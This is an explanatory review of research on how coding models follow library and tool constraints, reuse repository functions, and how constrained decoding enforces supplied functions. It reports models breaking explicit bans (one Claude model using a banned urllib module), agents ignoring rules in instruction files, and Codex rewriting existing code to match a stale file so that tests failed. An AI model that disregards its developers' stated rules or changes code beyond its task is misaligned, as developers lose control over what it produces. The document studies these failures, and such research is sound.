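Strong recent models follow most requirements about which functions, libraries and tools to use, but they more often break those that oppose their defaults. In a test of 12 recent models, the difference was about 12 percentage points. A strong habit doesn't always lead to a failure. For example, one Claude model avoided some of Python's most common features in every program when told to, but broke a ban on a less common module every time.

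### What models choose when the choice is free

*A Study of LLMs’ Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined which libraries and languages eight models from 2022 to 2024 choose when the prompt doesn't name one. In up to 45% of cases, the models used a popular library such as NumPy that the task didn't need and the reference solution didn't use. However, the prompts, printed in an earlier version of the study (*LLMs Love Python*, Twist, Syme and colleagues, 2025), told the models to import at least one external library, so they had to pick one even when they would otherwise have used none. The 45% figure therefore shows which library the models favour, but probably overstates how often they would add it unasked.

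The models also favoured Python, using it for 90 to 97% of benchmark problems that any language could solve. Twist and colleagues also asked them to write the initial code for five new projects, such as a low-latency trading platform. The researchers considered faster languages like C++ and Rust more suitable for these projects, but Python was still the most-used language in 58% of cases, and no model used Rust.

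In 83% of cases, the models' language choices contradicted the rankings they gave when asked separately for the best languages for the same projects, so their habits don't simply reflect what they would recommend. (Eight models and five projects make 40 combinations, so these percentages probably mean 23 and 33 of them.)

Newer coding agents also tend to build components themselves. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Claude Code 2,430 open-ended prompts that named no tools. When asked to add feature flags, which turn a feature on for only some users, it wrote its own system instead of recommending LaunchDarkly, a commercial service. Amplifying, which published the study, counted custom code in 252 of 2,073 choices (12%), more than any other answer. This is partly because custom code is an option in every category, unlike a payment service, for example.

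Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports that custom code made up 21.4% of Claude Fable's choices, up from 11% two model generations earlier. In all 16 cases where the agent wrote its own cache (a store for data that a program needs again soon), it left a note naming Redis, a widely used product, as the replacement, so it evidently knew of the alternative. These choices broke no rule, because the prompts did not require any particular tool, but they show that a developer who does require one may have to overcome the model's habit of writing its own code.

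### Ordinary and counter-intuitive constraints

Tang mainly studied whether short tags could replace full sentences in a prompt, but also tested requirements directly. The 12 tasks were split equally among web pages, server programs and Python tools, and each had six constraints. Tang labelled two of the six for each task counter-intuitive in advance because they ruled out what a model would probably write. For example, one Python tool had to load code with exec() instead of the usual importlib.

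One model wrote a design, a second wrote the program, and a third audited it. Seven combinations of models attempted every task with three wordings of the constraints, which produced 247 complete runs. A script then searched the code for patterns such as forbidden imports.

| What the constraint covers | Counter-intuitive? | Failures in 247 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language or framework | No | 0 |
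| Styling method or banned dependency | Yes | 26 (10.5%) |
| Banned way of implementing something | Yes | 20 (8.1%) |
| Architecture | No | 1 (0.4%) |
| Output format | No | 0 |
| Limits on dependencies | No | 0 |

Tang reports 99.8% compliance with ordinary constraints and 90.5% with counter-intuitive ones. The failure counts in the table give 99.9% and 90.7%, a negligible difference. The script originally flagged 73 failures, and corrections to its rules reduced that to 47. Tang reviewed the flagged failures by hand but only 30 of the passes, too few to rule out that the script missed a few percent of violations.

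The wording of the constraints made no detectable difference. Programs satisfied 97.2% of constraints written as tags, 96.3% of those written as short phrases and 97.0% of those written as full sentences. In a smaller test with Claude Opus, compliance was 94.4% whether the model writing the program received the constraints again or only the design document based on them. All three wordings had the same content, and Tang didn't test whether it helps to explain the reason for a rule or how to do without the forbidden code.

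Tang classed 36 of the 47 failures as "default bias", meaning that the program contained a recognizable standard pattern where the constraint required something else. Tang classed another ten as conflicts between constraints, and one fitted neither category.

### Two tasks behind the 36 failures

All 36 default-bias failures came from two web-page tasks. Both tasks required CSS Modules, which keep the rules for colours and layout in a separate file that the program imports. The models instead wrote the styling directly into the page's code in 17 of 21 runs of one task and 19 of 21 runs of the other.

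The first of these tasks also required the whole program in a single file, which is incompatible with CSS Modules. Tang attributes five failures to this conflict and the other 17 to default bias, but that makes 22 failures in 21 runs. The split is also hard to justify, because every run of the task had the same conflict. A model that put its styling in the page's code may have been obeying the single-file rule. Tang describes the whole experiment as single-file code generation, so the other task may have had the same problem.

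Without these two tasks, the gap shrinks from nine percentage points to little more than one. The other ten tasks had about 410 checks on counter-intuitive constraints between them, and accounted for only five or six of the 46 failures on such constraints. That is a failure rate of between 1% and 1.5%, compared with 0.1% for ordinary constraints.

### A ban on a whole module

Tang ran a follow-up without any styling tasks. A Claude Opus model wrote nine programs for each of four tasks, and each task had two bans on common Python habits. The model broke one of the eight bans in all nine programs and never broke the other seven.

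The model obeyed a ban on f-strings, among others. These are the usual way to insert a value into text in modern Python, as in f"{n} items". A program may insert values in many places, and a single f-string would have counted as a failure. The model also avoided the standard tools for logging, file paths and reading configuration files. The instruction was strong enough to overcome a large prior at each of these points.

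The ban it broke was on urllib, a package in Python's standard library with several parts. One part, urllib.request, fetches data from the web. Another, urllib.parse, splits a web address into pieces such as the host and the path. The prompt told the model to use a raw socket instead, which is a basic network connection. A socket needs the name of the host, so the program has to extract it from the address first. The model wrote the connection with a socket, as required, but used urllib.parse to take the address apart, roughly like this:

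`parts = urllib.parse.urlparse(url)`

`connection = socket.create_connection((parts.hostname, 80))`

The first line breaks the ban. The model could have split a simple address with ordinary text operations:

`host, _, path = url.removeprefix("http://").partition("/")`

Tang calls this partial default bias, because the model avoided urllib for the main job but still used it for a smaller one. The model may also have misread the ban. "No urllib, use a raw socket" can sound like a rule about how to fetch data, because a socket can replace only the part of urllib that fetches data. Tang acknowledges that a ban on a whole package is broader and easier to get wrong than a ban on one part of it.

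The model always obeyed the ban on f-strings and always broke the other ban. This makes it more plausible that the model misread the ban it broke, since habit alone would have to explain both results. A prompt that banned urllib.parse by name would help distinguish misreading from habit, but Tang didn't try one.

Tang's results therefore give only weak evidence that default bias is a general cause of failure, and better evidence that compliance varies sharply between constraints. Models broke three constraints in 81 to 100% of runs under every wording, and followed nearly all the others. A developer could find such frequently broken constraints in a few trial runs, and would do well to check whether each one conflicts with another rule or leaves part of the job without a permitted method.

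### Rules that oppose defaults in 12 models

In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 60 multi-turn coding tasks. Each task had 25 to 35 rules, and the researchers scored 256 different rules across the tasks.

The test for whether a rule opposed the models' defaults was to withhold the rule and observe what nine models did unprompted. If at least five behaved the same way, that behavior counted as the default. Most compliance tests give a model credit for following a rule it would have satisfied anyway, and this method corrects that.

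The models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of all rules, but only 66.1% to 78.6% of those that opposed a default. Every model did worse on these rules than overall, by an average of 5.8 points. This understates the difference, because the overall figure includes the rules that oppose a default, which make up about half of the total. The averages imply that the models followed about 72% of the rules that opposed a default and about 84% of the rest, a gap of 12 points.

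The exact figures may be unreliable because another language model, GPT-5.2, helped decide 87% of the verdicts. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge a sample, the two judges agreed on only 62% of the 116 comparable verdicts. But the direction of the result doesn't depend on the judge. All 12 models also did worse on rules that opposed a default among the verdicts that came from automatic checks alone, and the average gap grew from 5.8 to 13.1 points.

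A second problem is that fewer than half of the verdicts on such rules relied on a default that the researchers had measured by withholding the rule. Most of the rest relied on the researchers' own judgment. Many rules also had nothing to do with functions or libraries. One, for instance, forbade an extra documentation file, which two agents wrote anyway.

Models complied less often overall here than in Tang's study, perhaps because they had to keep track of many more rules over a longer task. The results also don't support Tang's suggestion that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y". Models failed 23.8% of the rules that required an action or a minimum amount, and 20.8% of those that forbade an action or set a maximum. The two groups of rules covered different behaviours, so this isn't a direct comparison either.

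### Do agents obey a project's instruction file?

The models tested in Harness-IF followed 79.1% of the rules in project instruction files such as AGENTS.md. Huang and colleagues also gave nine slightly older models prompts whose parts contained contradictory rules. In these conflicts, the models followed rules in project files about as often as those in system prompts and user messages, and more often than those in descriptions of tools or skills.

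Agents do seem to use the tools that a file names. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) counted the commands that four agents ran while working on real projects. The agents used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. For project-specific tools, the figures were 2.5 and fewer than 0.05. Part of the difference may come from the projects, because a file is more likely to mention uv if the project is set up for it. It may also be easier to prescribe the commands an agent runs while working than the functions its finished program calls.

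Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code followed another, such as print() in the file and logging in the code. They had Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, add a feature to each project. In the finished code, the agents had followed the file in 90.1% of 720 choices.

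This is strong evidence that recent agents can follow an instruction against a habit. Each pair of conventions appeared in both directions, so an agent that generally preferred logging to print() would have been told to use print() in about half of the relevant projects. Even if every departure from the file occurred in that half, the agents would still have followed the file against their preference about 80% of the time.

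The instruction also had more influence than the surrounding code, which had strongly affected whether older models chose deprecated functions or their replacements. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 final replies but still usually followed the file. The main exceptions were conventions for storing money and configuration, where it followed the file in fewer than half of its choices.

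Following the file this closely causes trouble when it is out of date. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests failed. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, likewise found that agents follow a written standard even when it prescribes worse code than the project already has. But when Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's own instruction file that gave existing code precedence, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

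Compliance looks much worse in a study of real projects. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) collected 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents made in 268 public repositories. They had a language model write a script to check each rule in the instruction files, and could check 2,053 rules against at least one commit. Agents followed 54.4% of these rules in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none.

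Faulty scripts may account for a good part of the 37.3%. Voria and colleagues inspected 94 scripts and found that 27 didn't correctly check what the rule asked for. The most common mistake was to treat an example in a rule as a requirement. For a rule that test files be named in the style of test_cart.py, such a script might look for a file with exactly that name and report that agents never followed the rule. The scripts also read whole files, so they could count violations that were there before the agent's changes. Many scripts erred in the agents' favour, however, by reporting compliance when a commit contained nothing to check.

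The split between rules that agents always follow and rules that they never follow also arises partly because about a quarter of the rules had only one relevant commit, so they could only fall into one group or the other. But among rules with at least five relevant commits, agents still followed 86% either always or never, which resembles the sharp differences between constraints in Tang's results. Voria and colleagues didn't test whether the rules that agents never followed were the ones that opposed their defaults. They also didn't observe what the agents would have done without the file, so some of the rules that agents always followed may have described what they would have written anyway.

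## Coding agents that rewrite functions already in the repository

Instruction files name the tools and conventions they require, but most functions in a project appear in no such file, so an agent can use them only if it finds them while it works. Agents in 2026 missed many of these functions, and they also rewrote functions they had just read, including some they had written themselves. The most detailed evidence comes from RepoReuse, a benchmark that Ma and colleagues released in September 2026. The best agent called 75.7% of the library functions that a reference solution used, and 86.4% of the functions it had written itself in earlier tasks.

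### What counts as reuse

RepoReuse has 75 chains of tasks in five Python libraries, including the charting library seaborn. Each chain has five tasks, called turns, and in each turn the agent writes a new file with three functions. Every turn starts a new session with no memory of the previous ones, but the files stay in the project, so later turns can build on them. From turn 2 on, the prompt lists the functions from earlier turns, with their arguments and results, and encourages the agent to reuse them. The prompt doesn't list the library's own functions. It only includes a general instruction to find and reuse existing modules "where it makes sense", so the agent can use those functions but doesn't have to.

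To generate the tasks automatically, a program first maps which functions in a library call which others. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, follows this map from function to function, picks a few related ones, and writes a task that needs them, along with a reference solution and tests. A script checks that the reference solution calls the chosen functions, which become the agent's targets for that turn. From turn 2 on, each turn has an average of 1.9 targets from the library and 2.4 from earlier turns.

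Ma and colleagues calculate two rates for each turn:

reuse rate = targets that the new code calls directly / all targets

recall = targets of which the agent read at least one line during the turn / all targets

They also look for duplicated logic. A target counts as rewritten if the new code doesn't call it but does call at least 80% of its helpers, meaning the functions the target calls other than Python built-ins. For a target with five helpers, that means calling at least four. The test applies only to targets with at least three helpers, and it misses rewrites that reach the same result by other means, such as a plain loop. Once a chain contains one rewrite, the chain counts as duplicated for all later turns.

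### Four models in two frameworks

The researchers tested four models, each in two agent frameworks (the software that lets a model act on a project). In mini-SWE-agent the model can only enter shell commands, while OpenCode gives it separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. They ran each of the eight combinations on 75 chains of five turns, for a total of 3,000 turns.

| Framework | Model | Library targets called | Own targets called | Library targets read | Turns that pass all tests | Chains with a rewrite by turn 5 |
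| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.8% | 71.1% | 52.7% | 48.8% | 60.0% |
| mini-SWE-agent | DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 68.8% | 84.2% | 61.4% | 66.4% | 33.3% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-plus | 48.9% | 67.7% | 36.2% | 27.7% | 57.3% |
| mini-SWE-agent | GLM-5.3 | 55.3% | 71.7% | 47.2% | 44.3% | 58.7% |
| OpenCode | GPT-5.6 Terra | 61.6% | 67.0% | 42.3% | 44.5% | 52.0% |
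| OpenCode | DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 75.7% | 86.4% | 61.4% | 72.3% | 25.3% |
| OpenCode | Qwen3.7-plus | 50.5% | 67.8% | 35.1% | 30.4% | 69.3% |
| OpenCode | GLM-5.3 | 56.1% | 73.7% | 51.5% | 44.3% | 50.7% |

The choice of model affected reuse of library functions more than the choice of framework did. Switching frameworks changed a model's reuse by at most 7 points, while the best and worst models differed by 20 points in one framework and 25 in the other. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash reused the most, solved the most turns and left the fewest duplicates. A more capable model may do better at both reuse and correctness, so this doesn't show that reuse made its programs correct.

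These are the average changes in behavior from the start of a chain to its end, across the eight combinations. The figures for library targets called are calculated from the individual combinations' results.

| Measure | First turn with such targets | Turn 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Library targets read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Library targets called | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Own targets called | 83.9% | 69.1% |
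| Chains with a rewrite | 13.8% | 50.8% |

Ma and colleagues report that pass rates barely moved over the same turns.

The share of chains with a duplicate is cumulative and can never fall, so its growth doesn't necessarily mean that the agents became more prone to rewriting as the chains went on. If 13.8% of the chains without a duplicate gained one in every turn, the share after five turns would be 1 − (1 − 0.138)⁵, or about 52%, slightly above the measured 50.8%. But the agents did keep adding duplicates at a steady pace, and nothing removed the old ones.

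### Never found, or found and not used

Comparing recall with reuse can show why an agent did not call a function. For the agents' own functions, every combination read at least 98.9% of the targets in the turn where it needed them but called only 67.0 to 86.4%. The agents had opened almost all of the functions they did not call, so better search could hardly have helped.

For library functions, the averages give only the minimum share of targets that agents read without calling, or called without reading. In turn 1, agents read 83.6% of the targets and called 64.5%, so they read at least 19.1% without calling them. That is more than half of the 35.5% they didn't call. In turn 5, they called 61.2% but read only 35.4%, so they called at least 25.8% without reading the source in that turn. They may have copied these calls from their own earlier files, or known the functions from training, since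 all five libraries are mature and widely used.

The fall in reading thus had little effect on agents' reuse of library functions, which dropped by only about 3 points, but it could still have led to incorrect calls. The instructions for writing tasks called for problems that depend on conventions a function's signature doesn't reveal, such as the order in which it returns coefficients. An agent that copies a call without reading the function can easily miss such a convention.

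"Read and not used" also includes functions that the agent didn't deliberately reject. If an agent displays a long file to look up one function, it is counted as having read every function in the file. This matters less for the agents' own functions, because the prompt listed each one with a description of what it did.

### A function read in full and written again

In one seaborn chain, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash bypassed a function it had written one turn earlier. The function, center_within_groups(), subtracts each group's average from the values in that group, and it passed all the tests in turn 4. The task in turn 5 was to summarize the centered values in each category, and the prompt listed center_within_groups() with its arguments, result and behavior. The agent read the function's source in full but didn't import it. Instead, it rewrote the grouping and centering in a 262-line file, which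 passed all ten tests. The reference solution called the existing function and was 68 lines long.

The agent had some excuse for not reusing center_within_groups(), which returns plain rows of values, with the column names stored separately. To summarize those values by category, a program has to find the right columns and sort the rows back into their groups. A human developer might have moved the centering step into a small helper that both functions could call, but the prompt told agents not to modify existing files. The agent could either work with the inconvenient result or repeat the logic.

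The same rule makes the figures for the agents' own functions harder to interpret, because an agent that finds a mistake in its earlier work can't correct it and may have good reason to write a new version. Such mistakes were common. In OpenCode, Qwen3.7-plus passed all tests in only 30.4% of turns, so about 70% of its files contained at least one error. Ma and colleagues don't report whether agents bypassed their faulty functions more often than their correct ones. Errors can't explain every rewrite, though, since center_within_groups() had passed its tests.

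### Is the reference solution the right standard?

The target functions are the ones that a single reference solution calls, though a different design may be just as good. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote each reference solution and was told to use the collected functions, so the solutions probably call more existing code than a typical developer would. The scoring also counts only direct calls. If the reference solution calls one function from turn 3 and another from turn 4, and the turn-4 function already calls the turn-3 function, an agent that calls only the turn-4 function gets half the credit even though it duplicates no code.

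For these reasons, 100% isn't a sensible goal, and nobody knows what experienced programmers would score, because RepoReuse has no human comparison. The differences between models are more reliable, because all of them faced the same tasks and library targets. Some called half of those targets, while others called three quarters. The duplication measure is also less open to the objection, because it only counts cases where the agent skipped a function and then called nearly all of the helpers that function uses.

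The sample is narrow, with five Python libraries and four models, none from Anthropic or Google. But *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds some evidence from an ordinary project. The researchers examined 617 pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review) to crewAI, an open-source Python project. They converted each function into a list of numbers that represents what the code does, then compared every new function with every existing one. A pull request's score was the similarity of its closest match, ignoring functions that had only been moved or renamed. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for humans.

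This score can rise without more duplication. It is the highest match in a pull request, so a change that adds more functions has more chances of a high score. Both averages are also low for a score based on the closest match in an entire project, which suggests that many pull requests added no functions and scored zero. Agents might score higher partly because they add functions more often. The same study found that reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests were, if anything, less negative than those on humans', so human review may not catch the duplicates that tests miss.

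### A list of functions helped more than their source code

Ma and colleagues also varied what the prompt contained about earlier turns, using Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode. The agent's earlier files were always in the project. One version of the prompt didn't mention them, the standard version listed their interfaces (each function's name, arguments, result and behavior), and another included their complete source code.

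| Information about earlier turns | Own targets called | Library targets read | Tests passed | Chains with a rewrite by turn 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.0% | 55.5% | 72.4% | 89.3% |
| List of interfaces | 67.8% | 35.1% | 71.9% | 69.3% |
| Full source code | 29.2% | 38.5% | 70.2% | 94.7% |

The list more than doubled reuse, while the full source code did no better than saying nothing. It is tempting to conclude that a short summary works better than the code itself, but the prompts differed in other ways. Only the interface list came with a sentence encouraging the agent to reuse the functions, as the researchers acknowledge. (All three versions had the general advice to reuse existing modules where it made sense.)

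The list also opened with the statement that the repository "already contains" the modules. The source-code version introduced the files as ones "submitted by this same harness in earlier rounds" and labelled each with its path, length in bytes and checksum. It did not include an explicit statement that the files were still available to import, so an agent could have taken the text for a record of past work and copied from it. Ma and colleagues could have separated these explanations by adding the encouragement and the statement about the repository to the source-code version, or by removing both from the list, but they did neither.

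The experiment also shows that the decline in reuse over a chain was mostly a decline in the benefit of the interface list. With the list, Qwen3.7-plus called 82.9% of its own targets in turn 2 and 58.9% in turn 5. The share barely fell without any information (34.2% to 32.1%) or with source code (29.6% to 29.1%). The list had grown from three functions to twelve by turn 5, and longer lists may have less influence on what an agent does.

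The list also had a drawback. Agents with it opened about half as many files per turn as agents without it (13.5 against 27.7) and called fewer of the library targets (50.5% against 58.9%). Knowing about some existing functions seems to have made them less likely to look for others.

### Imitating code instead of calling it

Coding agents can follow the conventions of the code around them, so ignoring that code isn't why they bypass existing functions. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four agents add an endpoint (a web address that returns data) to a small project. Each task left one choice open, such as whether to return an ID as a number or as a string. With no examples in the project, all four agents preferred the same option. When every existing endpoint used the other option and the prompt asked the agents to follow existing conventions, they switched in 359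 of 360 trials.

The agents copied mainly from the closest files. In some trials, the three existing endpoints for the same kind of data used one option while three endpoints for another kind used the opposite. The agents followed the closer group about 96% of the time.

An agent can follow a repository's conventions very well and still produce duplicates, because closely imitating a neighbouring function repeats its logic, whereas reuse means calling the function. This imitation may add to models' tendency to write code that is familiar from training. However, Zhu and colleagues studied choices of a line or two, so their results don't show how often agents imitate whole functions.

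### When agents extend their own programs

In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents start each of 36 problems with an empty folder and extend their own program through several stages, with 196 stages across all problems. The instructions specify only the program's external behavior, so the agent decides how to divide it into functions. Unlike in RepoReuse, the agent may rewrite anything it wrote before.

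The researchers measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other lines in structure or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated:

weight of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = weight of functions with complexity above 10 / weight of all functions

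Complexity here is the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with every branch. For example, a program might have one function of complexity 12 and 100 lines, with a weight of 120, and ten functions of complexity 2 and nine lines each, with a weight of 6 each. Its erosion would be 120/180, or 67%.

Across 15 models, verbosity rose in 75.5% of the runs and erosion in 77%. Duplication caused nearly all of the increase in verbosity. Structurally duplicated code grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%. In one run with Claude Opus 4.7, the program's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines. It handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, when one small helper function could have handled them all.

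Agents' code had an average verbosity of 0.44, against 0.19 in 473 open-source Python projects. The comparison is loose because the agents were writing small programs from scratch, while developers had often worked on the open-source projects for years. Verbosity also grew about seven times as fast per step in agents' code, but this probably overstates the difference, since each stage of a problem adds a whole feature and a human commit may change a few lines. The newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, had the lowest average verbosity, at 0.33 and 0.32, while the other 13 models ranged from 0.41 to 0.51.

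Telling GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits lowered its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but the share of stages in which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Orlanski and colleagues found that such prompts mostly improved code quality at the start of a problem, and that quality usually still declined afterward. With GPT-5.4, however, quality improved over the course of a problem.

### Systems designed to build their own libraries

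Reuse should be much easier when a model writes the functions itself, stores them for later and is prompted to use them. Several research systems work this way. *LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes one that proves theorems in the Isabelle language and saves useful lemmas (intermediate results) in a growing library. *TroVE* (2024) describes another that writes Python functions to answer questions about mathematics and tables. Both papers credit the libraries with more accurate solutions.

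Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked how often LEGO-Prover and TroVE reused the lemmas and functions they had saved. LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, and 1,233 of them appeared in the prompts that led to successful proofs. Only one lemma appeared word for word in two different proofs. Counting lemmas by name, which allows for edits, raised the number to six. On 3,201 mathematics questions, TroVE kept 15 functions and reused two of them in a total of three correct solutions.

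*LEGO-Prover* counts any use of a stored lemma, while Berlot-Attwell and colleagues count only lemmas used for at least two problems, so their results need not conflict. *LEGO-Prover* reports that stored lemmas helped with 24% of 135 solved problems. In about half of these cases the proof contained the lemma itself, and in the others the model wrote a new lemma modelled on it. Of the lemmas that proofs contained directly, 71% came from a process that writes lemmas in response to requests from the prover, so many were probably written for a single problem.

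A larger follow-up confirmed this for newer models. Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, ran LEGO-Prover with five models, including the reasoning model o3-mini. By name, 346 lemmas appeared in at least one successful proof, and only four appeared in more than one. They also tested whether the model reused lemmas in altered form, using this measure:

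soft use = length of the longest sequence of tokens that lemma and proof share, in the same order / length of the lemma

At a threshold of 0.7, almost no proof shared a lemma with another. At thresholds where sharing had reached zero, 30 to 40% of proofs still closely followed some lemma. With Llama 3.1 8B, the system solved 30.9% of the problems when it could not pass lemmas between them, compared with 29.0% when it could.

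How often TroVE reuses functions depends on the task. On questions about tables, it reused them thousands of times. With one model, it called total_cost() in 2,716 correct attempts. Most of the reused functions were very simple, such as ones that find a sum, a median or the most common value.

### Reuse without better results

The libraries may also have contributed little to the systems' accuracy. TroVE makes 15 attempts at each question and takes the most common answer, while the baseline in the original comparison seems to have made far fewer. Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, gave both 15 attempts. The baseline's accuracy was then 24% instead of the reported 12%. TroVE reached 25% only after the researchers corrected an error in how it chose its answers. In the 2024 study, preventing TroVE from using its library at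 all raised its accuracy on number theory from 25.8% to 29.0%.

Even a system that reuses its functions may gain nothing from them. AgentOptimizer, also part of the 2026 study, learned more substantial functions than TroVE and called them regularly. With GPT-4o it solved 64.2% of a set of geometry problems, while a simpler agent without the library solved 66.3% at about a ninth of the cost.

More recent agents store written instructions and procedures, called skills, instead of functions. In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents work through 100 related tasks in each of several fields and update their skills after every task. GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, accumulated more skills than stronger models but reused them less often. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 did better when they could learn from earlier tasks, but a skill library helped them no more than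 keeping the earlier tasks and feedback in their prompt. Over three fields, their average score was 0.57 with either method and 0.47 when they started each task afresh.

### Should a model reuse code word for word?

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si ask whether models should aim for exact reuse, or whether that is too brittle and they should adapt old solutions to new problems. Their data can't settle this, partly because the problems may offer little to reuse. After looking through the mathematics questions, they suspected that the questions were too varied, and that Python's libraries already covered what the questions had in common. RepoReuse doesn't have this weakness, because every task is built around functions that the agent could call.

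Adapting a copy of a mathematical proof does little harm, because Isabelle checks the new version and nobody has to maintain it afterwards. A company has to maintain every copy of its code, so a developer would usually change an existing function that almost fits, or move the shared part into a new function that both places can call. RepoReuse's rule against editing files prevented both options. SlopCodeBench allowed them, but the amount of duplicated code in the agents' programs still nearly doubled.

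## What makes models use supplied functions more

The largest measured gains come from training a model on a library and from giving it lessons from earlier programs. In tests with unfamiliar libraries, each raised the share of solved tasks by almost 20 percentage points on average. Prompts and decoding rules take less work but usually help less. None of the experiments shows how to make a model reliably prefer get_length() to an equally good len(), partly because most measured whether programs worked, not whether they used the required functions.

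A prompt raises k, the factor by which an instruction multiplies the odds that the model calls the supplied function. Training changes the odds the model starts with. A decoding rule can prevent the model from calling len().

### What a prompt can do about finding and choosing

When an agent might not find the functions it has, a simple remedy is to list their interfaces in the prompt, which more than doubled one agent's reuse of its own functions. To influence which functions a model chooses, a developer can list the permitted and forbidden ones, but GPT-4 still called a forbidden original function in 43% of its programs when Hajali and Budvytis used such a prompt.

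Rewording such rules made no detectable difference in Tang's experiment. Activation steering can push a model from one library towards another, but it requires access to the model's internal activations. A prompt alone leaves the forbidden function available at every call.

### Blocking tokens while the model writes

The software that runs a model can enforce some rules directly, because the model only supplies probabilities and the software picks the token. Researchers call this constrained decoding. As *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) explains, a checker examines every token that could come next. It assigns the token a 1 if the text could still satisfy the rule and a 0 if it couldn't. The software multiplies each probability p by this number m and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

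new probability of token j = mⱼpⱼ / (m₁p₁ + m₂p₂ + … + mₙpₙ)

The checker can prevent calls to nonexistent functions by arranging all valid names in a tree of tokens, as in *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025). If a library contains only get_length() and get_minimum(), the model can continue "get_" only with the beginning of "length" or "minimum". The paper's system also blocks arguments for functions that take none.

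*DocCGen* (Pimparkhede, Kammakomati and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Bash, the language of typed commands on Linux, and to Ansible, which configures servers through structured text files. The system searches the documentation for the tool that best fits the request, then fetches a template that the researchers prepared from that tool's documentation. It copies the fixed parts of the template into the output and lets the model fill in the open parts. Where the documentation lists the valid options, the system sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero. When an option changes what may come next, the system changes the template to match. If the model starts to end its output before filling in a required field, the system makes it fill in the field first.

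One request was to restart a device from "fastboot" mode into the same mode, which requires the command `fastboot reboot bootloader`. An older system, which only put documentation into the prompt, generated `fastboot reboot path/to/devicefile`. DocCGen's template listed "reboot bootloader" as a valid option, which led the model to generate the right command.

The table gives the results for StarCoder2 7B, an open code model, on tools that didn't appear in its fine-tuning data.

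| Method | Bash commands identical to the reference | Ansible output that satisfies the tool's rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned model alone | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| Search chooses the tool | 8.1% | 22.5% |
| Search chooses the tool, and decoding rules limit the options | 10.2% | 57.0% |

The decoding rules improved the validity of commands much more than their correctness. Correctness was measured by exact match with the reference, which is a strict standard because different commands can do the same thing. The search found the right Bash tool for only 38% of requests, and for the rest the rules produced a command for the wrong tool. The search could also replace a better choice by the model. For Ansible modules that were in its fine-tuning data, StarCoder2 7B chose the right module 78% of the time by itself, compared with 68% for the search.

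DocCGen can force the use of a tool because a Bash command begins with the tool's name, but a Python program has no fixed place for a supplied function such as get_length(). A rule restricting the model to valid function names takes effect only when the model starts to write a library call, and does not affect programs without one. If len() were banned, the model could still write its own counting loop. Developers could prevent a program from ending until it contains get_length(), much as DocCGen does with required fields, but the model could then add a call that serves no purpose.

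### When a valid name is the wrong one

Blocking invalid tokens one at a time can also lead a model to a function it would hardly ever have chosen. Li, Li and Li (2025), in *AdapTrack*, show this with a program that has to compute the rank of a matrix using version 2.0 of the PyTorch library. The correct function is linalg.matrix_rank(), but the model prefers the outdated matrix_rank():

| Function | Probability without the rule | Valid? | Probability with the rule |
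| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| matrix_rank() | 57.44% | No | 0% |
| linalg.matrix_rank() | 19.21% | Yes | 20.12% |
| matrix_power() | 0.20% | Yes | 57.70% |

The rule makes matrix_power(), which does something else, almost 300 times as likely. The model starts with the token "matrix" 60% of the time, and the checker allows this because matrix_power() and matrix_exp() both begin that way. After "matrix_", the model gives "rank" a probability of 99.59%. The checker blocks "rank", and nearly all of that probability goes to "power".

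AdapTrack lets the decoding software return to earlier tokens and choose again. When most of the model's probability after "matrix_" falls on invalid continuations, AdapTrack lowers the probability of the earlier token "matrix" from 60.46% to 0.55% and usually chooses again from the start. This preserves the valid functions' original odds relative to one another. Compared with ordinary constrained decoding, it produced relative accuracy gains of up to 361% on artificial tasks with old TensorFlow functions and up to 39% on real code from GitHub. On HumanEval, where the rules concerned data types, the largest gain was 7.84%.

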